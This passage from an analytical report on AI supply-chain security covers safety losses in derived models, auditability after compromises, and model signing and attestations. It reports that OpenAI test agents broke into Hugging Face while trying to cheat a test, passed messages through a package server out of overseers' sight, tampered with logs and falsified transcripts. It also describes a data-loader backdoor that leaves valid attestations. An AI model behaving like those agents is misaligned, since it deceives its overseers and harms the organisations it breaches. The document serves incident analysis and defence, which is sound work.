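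Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, measured safety losses in public models derived from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B. Each model's score is the percentage of harmful requests and attacks that failed, averaged over five test sets. Eight of the 11 derived models scored lower than their parent and three scored higher. Only three of the eight fell by more than five points. The paper reports an average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama group, but that includes the base model that the Instruct version was made from. Without the base model, the average loss is 3.1 points.

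The models' descriptions did not predict these results well. A model labelled "Abliterated" lost 1.9 points, while Sushi-Coder, a programming model, lost 13.5. Qwen3-1.7B-FC gained 18.5 points on safety, but its score for answering harmless requests fell by 29.7, so it may look safe partly because it refuses so many requests. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so eight out of 11 is not an estimate of the rate across Hugging Face.

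They also tried to restore the lost refusals with a method that is roughly the reverse of abliteration. They compared the parent's internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts to find a direction v, then changed selected weight matrices W in the derived model:

new W = W + λv(vᵀW)

Here λ sets the strength of the change. With this patch, safety scores in the Llama group rose by about 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost. The researchers do not claim that the patch would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

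Studies of medical models contradict one another. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) asked models high-risk medical questions. On its measure of unsafe answers, a Llama model called UltraMedical was 59.6 percentage points worse than its parent, and one called Aloe-Beta was 35.8 points better. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested models controlling a health-care robot and found the opposite, with UltraMedical models breaking safety rules less often than their general-purpose counterparts and Aloe models breaking them more often. The medical model did better in seven of the study's 14 comparisons, and there was no significant overall difference.

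The choice of parent model may explain part of the disagreement. The first study compared Aloe-Beta with a Llama base model, and base models have usually had little safety training to lose. Aloe-Beta's training data also included safety examples.

Other comparisons are just as mixed:

- *JMedEthicBench* (2026) found that medical training lowered the safety score of Qwen3-8B from 5.60 to 4.50, with a larger fall for the 32-billion-parameter version.
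- *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) found that a medical version of Qwen3-8B made biased judgments in 13 of 40 tests, against six of 40 for its parent. A gap that large could arise by chance about one time in nine.
- *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) found almost no difference in overall risk among six models. BioMistral mentioned high-risk drugs less often than its general-purpose counterpart but was more overconfident.

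Outside medicine, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 12 variants of the OLMo 3 model and found higher rates of unsafe answers in variants other than the Instruct version. None of these studies tested a random sample of derived models, so how often such models lose their safeguards is not yet known. The evidence does show that a company should test the copy it plans to use.

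Many people deliberately remove safeguards from models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 3,471 original models with safeguards removed on Hugging Face and 8,164 compressed copies, mostly made by other people. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain. The search relied heavily on keywords, such as those in model names, so most of the models it found are probably labeled as uncensored. It would be more likely to miss a modified copy that keeps its parent's name with no mention of the change, and such a copy would also be more likely to mislead a company.

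### Testing components and testing systems

Safety may depend on the whole system more than on the model. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* illustrates this with a company's mental health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the case as a crisis. A language model then writes a reply suited to a crisis, and the company files a formal report about someone who may only have had a stressful day. Every component could have passed its own test. The paper argues that each organisation usually sees only the components it manages, so none can easily predict the combined result.

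The contradictory results for UltraMedical support this argument, because the same family of models did badly at answering medical questions and comparatively well at controlling a robot. A system can also compensate for a bad component; for example, an infusion pump with a strict dose limit will block a tenfold dose whichever model suggested it.

Even so, testing components can quickly remove some risks. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) describes a scan of a model's internal activity that takes 10 to 40 seconds, plus a test of its answers that takes two or three minutes. The researchers tried the scan on only 14 model configurations, but a hospital could use one like it to reject an obviously altered model before building anything around it. Others planning to use the same file could also use the result. Testing components separately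 can also help engineers find the faulty part if the finished system misbehaves. The cascading-effects paper acknowledges that model tests are useful and recommends audits of whole systems to "complement" them.

A hospital has good reason to reject a model that fails a component test, or to restrict what it can do, but a pass is not enough to justify using the model on patients, because the test left out the hospital's data, filters and equipment. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a checklist for the component test, covering whether the maker retested the model after further training and compared its safety with the base model's. The hospital could then run the complete assistant on past cases, with the pump disconnected, before anyone relies on it.

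### A leaked address and a rejected dose

Suppose a compromised library copies a clinic's patient records and the thief publishes them. A man finds his former partner's new address in the files, goes there and attacks her. This case does not follow the chain described earlier, because no AI component gave a dangerous answer. But the leak helped cause an injury, so there is a safety loss as well as a confidentiality loss. The man's decision to attack her affects who is liable, but not whether she was harmed. The investigator still needs evidence that the man got the address from the leak. If he heard it from a relative, the clinic's compromise caused only the confidentiality loss.

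Suppose the altered hospital assistant suggests a tenfold dose and the pharmacist rejects it. The hospital has suffered an integrity loss but no safety loss. The OECD uses the term "AI hazards" for events that could plausibly cause harm but have not yet done so. The hospital should still record the rejected dose, because the pharmacist may miss the next one. If the patient gets worse while the pharmacist spends an hour checking the prescription, the delay causes a safety loss.

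### The evidence on actual injuries

A limited search found no documented injury traced to a compromised AI dependency. The OECD's automatically written entry on the LiteLLM attack, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), describes exposed credentials and the risk of further break-ins, but no injury.

Incident records include alleged injuries that involve no known compromise of an AI component. The AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* lists a case in which parents in Lebanon allege that ChatGPT's responses reinforced their 15-year-old son's suicidal thinking before his death.

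The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that no such injury has happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July 2026, but the database covers only a fraction of the incidents that occur (AI Incident Database, 2026). Many of the known attackers wanted passwords and keys, which they could steal without changing any medical advice. Injury investigators may also stop once they find that an AI system gave bad advice, or may lack the version records needed to trace that advice to a compromise.

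## Auditability losses

An organisation suffers an auditability loss when it can no longer establish, to an outsider's satisfaction, what ran, where it came from and what it did. The outsider may be a customer, an insurer, a regulator or a court. After a compromise, outsiders usually need answers to five questions:

- Which component ran, and in which version?
- Where did it come from?
- Who changed it?
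- What did it do?
- Whom did it affect?

A company may be able to answer only some of these questions. The company in the email plugin example never logged the plugin's version, so it can't tell a supplier whether the plugin copied that supplier's messages.

A fair standard is whether a competent outsider with access to the evidence could reach the answer without trusting the company. The company has an interest in the answer, so its word is not enough. The standard also can't require convincing the most suspicious outsider, since some people will reject any evidence.

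With AI systems, that evidence can include the model itself. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has listed what outsiders need to investigate misbehaving AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, they need complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data. They also need to run the models and try to reproduce the behaviour. A company that deletes a suspect model to be safe may therefore destroy evidence.

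### Transparency, logging and accountability

Transparency means making information public. A company that keeps its records private but lets an auditor examine them is less transparent than one that publishes a long report nobody can check, but it is easier to audit.

Logging records events as they happen, but people also have to understand the records. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that people had noticed as early as May that agents were using an internal package server to exchange messages and reach the internet. The agents used the server so heavily that they caused an outage in early July, but the managers who dealt with it did not know about the agents' message board or what it meant.

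Accountability, in the everyday sense, means having to answer for what happened. An organisation can accept responsibility before outsiders can check the facts. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its models had carried out the attack, before anyone had published a detailed reconstruction. The question of responsibility can also stay open when there are good records. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, the security expert Schneier (2026) quoted a detailed account of the attack and then asked why the US authorities were not prosecuting OpenAI.

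### Lost records and records that never existed

A compromise can destroy or falsify records. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, both non-profits, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt's (2026) summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were falsified. The security site breached.company (2026) explains that the agents made one command appear in the log while a different command ran. Anyone who relied on such a transcript would be wrong about what the agent did.

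Defenders can destroy evidence too. According to breached.company, OpenAI's staff rebuilt the crashed package server on 5 July, which also erased the messages the agents had left there. Responders should copy a damaged system before they repair it.

In other cases, a compromise reveals that adequate records never existed. A company may have years of response-time logs but no record of what it needs to know, such as which plugin version was running.

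If somebody deleted entries, there may be a gap in their numbering, or a copy elsewhere may contradict what remains. If nobody recorded the plugin's version, there is no gap to find, so investigators have to look for indirect evidence such as old backups or the installer's leftover files.

### Whether a missing record is a loss

One could object that a company can't lose auditability it never had. If it did not record plugin versions, it could not have answered the supplier's question in January either, before the compromise. On this view, the attacker did not cause the poor record-keeping, which existed before the attack.

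Missing records cause losses only after a compromise. Suppose a company runs 20 assistants and learns that one of them uses a compromised model, but can't tell which. With good records, it would switch off one assistant for three days. Without them, it switches off all 20 for three days, losing 60 assistant-days instead of three. If it has also trained five adapters and can't tell which one used a poisoned dataset, it retrains all five, four of them unnecessarily. And if nobody can show whether the model's publisher or the company's own engineers introduced the bad version, the two sides may never settle who was to blame.

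This reply is only partly convincing. The 57 extra assistant-days are an availability loss, and the retraining is a cost of recovery. Both show that missing records make other losses worse, but not that there is a separate auditability loss. Missing records can also cause losses without a compromise, for example when a company fails a routine inspection.

The supplier still does not know whether a stranger has its messages, so it can't decide whether to warn its own customers. That is a disadvantage caused by the compromise. It makes sense to treat missing records as a weakness until the company needs them to answer a question raised by a compromise, and as an auditability loss after that. This follows the earlier distinction between a vulnerability and a compromise. An incident report should still note whether somebody destroyed the records or nobody made them, because the attacker is to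 blame only for the destruction.

### The evidence from the Hugging Face intrusion

The attack on Hugging Face mattered to every organisation that downloads models from the site, because an intruder might alter a model that thousands of organisations use. The agents got in through malicious datasets that Hugging Face's servers processed automatically. Hugging Face and OpenAI both concluded that the agents were looking for material to help them cheat on OpenAI's test.

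Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials. The company had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and described its container images and published packages as "verified clean". It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data, and did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

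On 27 July Hugging Face published a much fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Its investigators had recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July. According to the summary quoted by Schneier, they relied heavily on the agents' own logs. The agents had taken over a machine outside Hugging Face and used it as a base. While stopping the attack, staff retrieved logs from that machine and later matched them with the company's own.

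The number of recovered actions is a minimum, since it leaves out any action that neither set of logs captured. It is also a poor measure of what happened inside Hugging Face. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* add up to 17,613 actions, of which 4,914, or 28%, took place on 9 and 10 July. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents did not enter Hugging Face's production systems until 11 July. Most of the 17,613 actions failed.

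Even complete logs can be hard to read. The agents split, compressed and encrypted much of their data. noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets. To find the rest, the investigators had to reproduce the agents' encoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the credentials found by the simple search, most of the stolen credentials would have kept working.

The company's main claims rest on different kinds of evidence:

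| Finding | Evidence | What the evidence could miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agents carried out about 17,600 actions | The agents' logs, matched with Hugging Face's | Actions that neither set of logs captured |
| No sign of tampering with public models or datasets | Mainly, it appears, the reconstruction of the agents' actions | Changes that left no trace or looked like the owner's own |
| Container images and packages are clean | Their hashes match the expected ones | Changes that somebody made before computing the expected hashes |
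| Nobody copied an internal database in bulk | Records of network traffic | Small transfers |

### Why "verified clean" is the stronger claim

The value of a finding of "no evidence of tampering" depends on how likely the search was to find tampering. "Verified clean" means that something was checked against known correct values. Hugging Face publishes the container images and packages itself and knows what their hashes should be, so the comparison would have exposed any altered file.

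The company can't easily do the same for public models, because they belong to its users, who often change them. A different hash may only mean that the owner has published an update. An agent that changed a model with its owner's stolen password might leave the same traces as the owner. A model's publisher can check more easily if it recorded the file's hash before 11 July, because it can compare that hash with the file now on the site.

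A matching hash would not reveal a change made before Hugging Face built the package, and the agents had obtained permission to change code in some of its repositories. The company therefore also needed to check the code. noze reports that the company's review found no unauthorised changes, but that the agents had submitted a proposed code change to probe the build system. Dubach says, more carefully, that the company found no unauthorised change that shipped. He recommends stating separately what intruders could access, what they modified and what reached users.

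The traffic records support a narrower conclusion than noze's claim that they "rule out" bulk copying. Dubach notes that the finding covers only the machines Hugging Face examined, and neither account excludes the theft of a few records.

### Corrections and outside checks

Hugging Face changed its account as it learned more. It first wrote that the agents accessed test solutions in five customer datasets. skybrian copied that wording to a discussion forum in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. According to Dubach, the company softened the claim on 30 July to say only that the datasets appeared to be connected with the tests. It also clarified that the attack lasted four and a half days, including two and a half inside its own systems. Customers need the shorter period to work out which downloads to check. Dubach argues that dated corrections like these are good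 practice because they let readers see what the company knew at each point.

Hugging Face could not establish from its own logs who was responsible, and OpenAI did not know either. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and learned that they had already been cancelled. The companies needed each other's records for other details too. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, notes that OpenAI was the one to name Artifactory, the package server software whose flaw let the agents reach the internet.

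Outsiders have checked parts of the account. SC Media's *Dead drops in public* describes 544 files that the agents stored in two public repositories on Hugging Face. Analysts monitoring the site retrieved 510 of them. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on either company's logs, but the uploads span less than nine hours of an attack that lasted about 108 hours.

The METR and Redwood investigators had better access to OpenAI's side. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say they worked at the company for six days and that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms and limited the investigation to the week of the attack, although the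 agents had been misbehaving for about two months. An outsider can reasonably accept the report's findings about that week and still want to know about the rest of those two months.

The investigators were also studying the agents' behaviour, which is a separate question from whether anyone altered a model on Hugging Face. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but as of 16 August Dubach had seen no published findings from them. Until they publish findings, the claim that the public models are intact depends largely on Hugging Face's own account.

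### How much it means to find nothing

The value of an unsuccessful search can be calculated. Let p be the probability of tampering before the search and d the probability that the search would reveal it. Assuming no false alarms, the probability of tampering after the search finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

Suppose p is 10%, so 100 out of 1,000 similar intrusions would involve tampering. If the logs reveal tampering 90% of the time, investigators miss 10 of those 100 cases. They find nothing in those 10 or in the 900 intrusions without tampering, so about 1% of the 910 intrusions where they find nothing involve tampering. If the logs reveal tampering only 30% of the time, investigators miss 70 cases and find nothing in 970 intrusions, about 7% of which involve tampering.

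| Chance that the search would reveal tampering | Chance of tampering after it finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 7.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

These numbers show why Hugging Face's two claims differ so much in strength, but they are not estimates for Hugging Face, which published neither figure. Comparing hashes with trustworthy expected values belongs near the bottom of the table, while a search for signs of tampering could belong almost anywhere, depending on the logs.

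Several facts support a starting probability below 10% in this case. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and altering other people's models would not obviously have helped. A Hugging Face employee told Forlini that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the company's cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. According to breached.company, the agents tried to reach Hugging Face's main database but failed. The probability that they altered any one company's model is lower still, because Hugging Face hosts more than three million public repositories.

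The formula uses a single detection rate, which is a weakness because intruders who alter models may take more care to hide their tracks. Suppose intact logs reveal tampering 90% of the time, but half of the intruders who tamper also erase the evidence. The overall detection rate falls to 45%, and the chance that tampering occurred even though a search found none rises from 1.1% to 5.8%.

Often nobody knows what share of a model's lies an audit would detect. The METR and Redwood investigators used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read much of the material, even though it had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but were "not confident we would have detected it" (Mother Jones, *We're now relying on AI to police AI*, 2026). If an audit would catch few lies, finding none is weak evidence that the model was honest.

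A company can measure its detection rate before an incident. One employee could make 20 harmless unauthorised changes to test copies of its models, and colleagues could then look for them in the logs. If they find only six, a search that finds nothing after a real intrusion is weak evidence that the models weren't changed.

### LAION-5B and tracing forwards

Investigators often start with a model and trace it back to its components. When a component turns out to be bad, they have to find every model made from it. This is harder because a developer can record its own model's sources, but no single organisation knows everyone who has used a public dataset.

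LAION-5B is a dataset of about five billion images with captions, published by the non-profit LAION. Cesarano and Monperrus recount that in December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in it, or about one in every five million entries. By then developers had used the dataset to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, and nobody had a complete list of the models that others had built on top of it.

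LAION withdrew the dataset and in August 2024 released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. The release did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original. Cesarano and Monperrus wrote in 2026 that nobody could list all of those models. The people in the abuse images, who perhaps have the strongest claim to know which models developers trained on those images, therefore cannot get a full answer.

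The images in LAION-5B seem to have entered the dataset because LAION collected it automatically from the web, so this was probably a nonmalicious fault rather than a compromise in the sense used here. But the dataset's users would have faced the same search if an attacker had poisoned it.

Small gaps in the records add up quickly in such a search. Suppose 80% of makers name the sources they used. A developer trains a base model on the dataset, a second developer fine-tunes it, and a third merges the result with another model. An investigator can follow this chain from the dataset to the merged model only if all three named their sources. If they decide independently, the probability is

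0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

The investigator would therefore miss almost half of the models at the end of such chains.

Incomplete lists also harm developers whose models never used the dataset. Developers who downloaded a base model with no stated sources can't show that it is unaffected. They can withdraw their model, retrain it from a base with known sources, or keep it without knowing whether it is affected. Some who retrain will replace an unaffected model.

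Existing tools could prevent much of this. Cesarano and Monperrus describe systems that save a fixed, numbered snapshot of a dataset, so that a developer can record which version a training run used. This record lets the developer trace a model back to its data. To trace a dataset forward to the models that depend on it, the developer also has to publish the snapshot's identifier with the model, and everyone who builds on the model has to pass it on.

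### Recording the versions behind each response

A company can avoid most of these difficulties for its own assistant by recording which component versions produced each response. A monthly inventory is not enough, because a plugin may change twice in a week.

Whenever a component changes, the company can save a new list of all the versions in use, including the model, adapter, chat template, prompts, embedding model, index, filters and plugins. To save space, it can store the list's hash with each response instead of the full list. A typical hash is 32 bytes, so at 10,000 responses a day the hashes need less than 120 megabytes a year. The company also has to record what varies between responses: the model the routing library selected, the passages the index returned and the actions the plugins took.

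Suppose the hostile version of the email plugin ran from 3 to 6 March. The company searches for responses whose list includes that version and finds 30,000. The assistant sent an email in 1,100 of them, and 12 of those emails went to the supplier who is asking. The company can now tell that supplier which messages the attacker may have copied, and tell most of its other suppliers that they are unaffected.

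A compromised assistant could falsify such records, as OpenAI's agents did. The assistant should therefore be able to add records but not change or delete them. It's also better to have the mail server record which emails were sent than to rely on the assistant's own account. Dubach recommends timestamping model actions, tool use, logins and network traffic by one clock, so that investigators can put events from different systems in order.

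Hosted models remain a weak point because the company can log the model name that the provider reports, but the provider may change the model behind that name. To notice such changes, the company can ask the model the same test questions every day and save the answers. It would then know roughly when the behaviour changed, though not why.

Detailed logs also create a confidentiality risk, because they may contain contracts, personal information and passwords. The logging fault in LiteLLM, for example, wrote API keys in plain text. A company can reduce the risk by keeping version records for years but deleting the text of conversations sooner. But if it deletes the text too soon, it won't be able to establish what the assistant did. According to breached.company, OpenAI's agents left their first message on the package server on 12 May, and OpenAI linked its systems to the attack on 20 July,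 69 days later. A company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have lost the record of how such an episode began.

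## What hashes, signatures, attestations and bills of materials prove

A company that relies on a downloaded model may want evidence for five claims about it:

- These bytes are unchanged.
- This party published them.
- This process made them.
- These data went in.
- The model behaves as described.

Each claim needs a different record, and every record still requires the company to trust somebody.

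| Claim | Record that supports it | Whom the company must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| These bytes are unchanged | Hash | Whoever supplied the expected hash |
| This party published them | Signature | The publisher, to protect its key or account, and any service that vouches for its identity |
| This process made them | Attestation | Whoever runs the system that made the model and signed the statement |
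| These data went in | Dataset hashes in an attestation or, less reliably, a bill of materials | Whoever recorded the inputs, and whoever checked the data for poison |
| It behaves as described | Test results, which the tester can sign | The tester, to have covered the company's intended use |

Proving one of these claims does little to prove the others. If the account Mir2k had signed the models with hidden programs described earlier, the signatures would have been valid, because Mir2k did publish those models. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026), a paper on approving the work of AI agents, warns against treating attestations or inventories as proof that a system is safe or meets its requirements.

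### Signing a model made of many files

A model is usually a folder of files containing the weights, a tokenizer, settings and a chat template. The weights of a large model may fill dozens of files. If the publisher signed each file separately, an attacker could combine the current weights with an old, flawed template, and every signature would still be valid.

The OpenSSF Model Signing format covers the whole folder with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, presented it for the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The format works with several kinds of key. By default its software uses Sigstore, a public signing service that spares publishers from guarding a secret key for years. The steps below follow Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* and the instructions for the software, Sigstore's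 *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025):

1. The publisher's software computes a hash of every file in the folder.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest, with each file's path beside its hash.
3. It signs the manifest. To do this, the publisher logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft, or an automated training pipeline identifies itself. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a signing key to that identity for just long enough to sign one model.
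4. It records the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public log, which accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and receives proof that the log contains the entry.
5. The company downloads the model with its signature, certificate and proof. Its software checks that the signature is valid and comes from the identity the company expects, then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

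Suppose an attacker changes one word of the chat template on a download site. The template's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker puts the new hash in the manifest, the manifest no longer matches its signature. The attacker would then have to sign the new manifest, and the certificate would name the attacker instead of the publisher.

An attacker who takes over the publisher's account can get a certificate in the publisher's name. The log makes the false signatures visible but does not block them. Somebody has to check the log to notice them, so the software's instructions tell publishers to monitor it for their own identity. Sigstore overstates what a log can do in describing the log as a way to stop a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

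The company also has to know which identity to expect. The counterfeit of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have carried a valid signature from the account Open-OSS, and only a company that required OpenAI's identity would have rejected it. The attacker behind the false torchtriton package could also have signed it. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that most package signatures identify the publisher but not the index that distributed the file. The installer therefore needs a rule about where each package should come from, as well as a signature.

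LiteLLM's maintainers began signing their container images after the March 2026 attack. Users check a signature with the maintainers' public key, which is in the project's GitHub repository. The maintainers recommend fetching the key by commit identifier instead of by version label. Anyone who could move the label could substitute another key, and malicious images signed with that key would then pass the check.

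### Attestations about training

In-toto is a format for signed statements about the steps that produce a piece of software. Each statement has a subject, the hash of one or more files, and a predicate, the signer's claims about them. The model signature described above is an in-toto statement whose subject is the list of paths and hashes. Its developers plan to use the predicate for facts such as those on a model card, the page where a publisher describes a model.

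SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for how somebody built a file. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it covers the identity of the builder, the build instructions, the parameters, the environment variables and the hashes of the dependencies. Google (2023) proposed applying the same scheme to models by treating training as a build and training data as a dependency. For a contract-reading model, the entries might look like this:

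| SLSA entry | Ordinary library | Contract-reading model |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Hash of the package | Hashes of the weights files |
| Builder | Build server | Training cluster |
| Instructions | Build script | Training script |
| Parameters | Compiler settings | Learning rate, batch size, random seed |
| Dependencies | Hashes of other packages | Hashes of the base model and datasets |

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose also recording the processor type, the driver versions and a checksum of the training log. Because the statement contains the model's hash, nobody can attach a good record to a different file. They also propose a gate that checks the evidence supplied with each model and admits, quarantines or blocks the model before it reaches a company's systems. The gate would quarantine an unsigned model in a format that can run code. This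 is a position paper, and they have not yet tested how well the gate works or how many harmless models it would hold up.

Evidence about training data is harder to interpret than evidence about a file. C2PA, an industry group that develops records of origin for images and other media, suggests storing a dataset's hash in a signed record. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* says the hash can show that a poisoning attack has not modified the dataset. However, the hash can reveal only changes made after it was computed, so it would not expose an attacker's pages that were already in the dataset.

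A list of inputs may also be incomplete. The maker in the earlier example, which secretly trained on contracts from a competitor's customers, could publish the hash of the licensed contracts. Anyone who had those contracts could confirm the hash, but nobody would learn about the others. Showing that nothing else went in requires a training system that controls which files the training program can read, and an attestation that records that restriction.

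Cesarano and Monperrus argue that in-toto and SLSA cannot represent the lineage of AI models, partly because both assume that each file has a single parent. The single-parent claim seems too strong, since SLSA provenance can list several dependencies, including both parents of a merged model. Their other examples are more convincing. A developer may train ten versions and release the one that passes a safety threshold. Changing the threshold would change which model users get, but not the training record. Companies also assemble prompts, passages and filters while the system runs, long after the training attestation is complete.

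### Bills of materials

A bill of materials covers a whole system rather than one component, as an attestation does. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software inventories, now have extensions for models, datasets and their settings. If a dataset is found to be poisoned, a company can search its inventories for the dataset's name instead of asking every team.

A signature on an inventory shows who vouched for it, but the inventory may still be wrong. It may also leave out important details. PyPI warns that "pip freeze", a common command for listing installed Python packages, gives names and versions but no hashes, so an altered copy of a package would look the same on the list as the genuine one. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes a tool that examines running systems and marks each entry as declared, inferred or unresolved, so an investigator can tell checked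 facts from guesses.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, tested how much of an inventory anyone could fill in from public information. They took the 97,940 models on Hugging Face with more than 100 downloads and ran a tool that reads each model's page and writes a CycloneDX inventory. The tool then scored each inventory out of 100:

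score = P × Σ (fields present / fields in category) × category's points

Here P is a penalty for missing important fields, such as 0.95 for a 5% deduction. The average scores by category were uneven:

| Category | Points available | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% |
| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 82% |
| Model card | 30 | 20% |
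| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% |

These averages add up to about 57 points, and penalties bring the mean to 54.31. No model scored above 68.7.

Even a score of 54 overstates what publishers documented, because every model got 20 points for required fields, such as the format version and a serial number, that the tool can fill in itself. The metadata score was 40% for nearly every model, which suggests that it also mostly reflects the tool. Entries that would help after a compromise were less common. Only 38,542 inventories, or 39%, named any dataset, and 25% gave training settings. Just 211 had a description with real content, although the tool may have failed to extract many that exist.

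The researchers generated all the inventories themselves, so the study measures what publishers disclose, not how many of them write inventories. It also counts a field as present whether or not the entry is true. A model's page that named a dataset without its version would count in full.

### Who signs, and who checks

Attestations are more common for software packages than they appear to be for models. npm, the main index of JavaScript packages, introduced them in 2023, and PyPI did in 2024. Santos-Grueiro (*A Difference Without a Distinction*, 2026) found that 43% of the npm packages and 40% of the PyPI packages he sampled had at least one release with an attestation. The shares for all packages are probably lower, because he sampled only packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026. In one sample, half of the popular candidates met that condition, compared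 with 14% of the randomly chosen ones.

*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the software for signing models in April 2025. In *Taming the Wild West of ML* (DevConf.CZ, 2025), developers described adding it to Kaggle, Google's site for datasets and models. The security firm HiddenLayer, which helped write the signing format and has an interest in its success, says that Kaggle and NVIDIA's model catalogue are adopting the format. A limited search found no count of signed models on any site.

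An attestation protects a user only if somebody checks it, and Santos-Grueiro's main experiment shows that checking can be awkward. pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. He tested the rule on the 1,000 most popular packages, and it blocked the latest version of 16. All 16 blocks could be explained without an attack. A single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand for an older version of the semver package, caused 14 of them.

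The rule would also have missed most past attacks. In a census of malware warnings, only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages had earlier evidence for pnpm to compare with. In a separate set of 12 attacks that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed, the rule flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases, but the attackers had enough access to add the missing evidence to 15 of those 17. Refusing releases less than a day old would have blocked 36 of the 41.

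A company could instead require every release to have the same signing identity as the one before. That rule raised an alarm for 75.8% of packages with at least two releases signed in this way, largely because the certificates include the branch or version label as well as the project. Comparing only the project's repository is more practical, but an attacker who can run a different workflow in the same repository would pass this check.

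### Valid records for a poisoned model

An outsider can check the build of ordinary software if it is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source code in the same environment gets the same bytes. A different hash means that something went wrong, perhaps because an attacker controlled the build server.

This check does not normally work for training. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the computer rounds the first sum back to 100,000,000. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Graphics processors split a sum among thousands of small units that may finish in a different order each time. The resulting differences are tiny, but each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so the differences grow over millions of steps and two runs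 end with different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a new driver or system library can change the results.

Engineers can often make a small training run repeatable by fixing the random seed, the hardware and the order of operations. Doing this slows the run and gets harder as the number of processors grows. An outsider repeating the run would also need the data and the same equipment.

Suppose an attacker gets into a maker's training cluster and changes the data-loading program so that it adds 250 poisoned documents in memory during training. The dataset on disk doesn't change. When training ends, the cluster records the hashes of the dataset, the training script and the weights, and signs the attestation. If the loading program is not among the recorded inputs, every entry is accurate. The model has a backdoor, but the company that downloads it finds that the files match the manifest,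 the signature is the maker's, the attestation is valid and the inventory is complete.

An outsider could not detect the attack by retraining the model on a clean cluster and comparing hashes, because the hashes would differ even without an attack. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that attestations move the problem instead of solving it, because the company no longer has to trust the file but must trust the system that signed the statement about it.

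The attestation would still be useful once somebody discovered the backdoor. It would record the cluster and the time of the run, so the maker could find every other model that came from that cluster while the attacker had access.

### Three ways to check a training run

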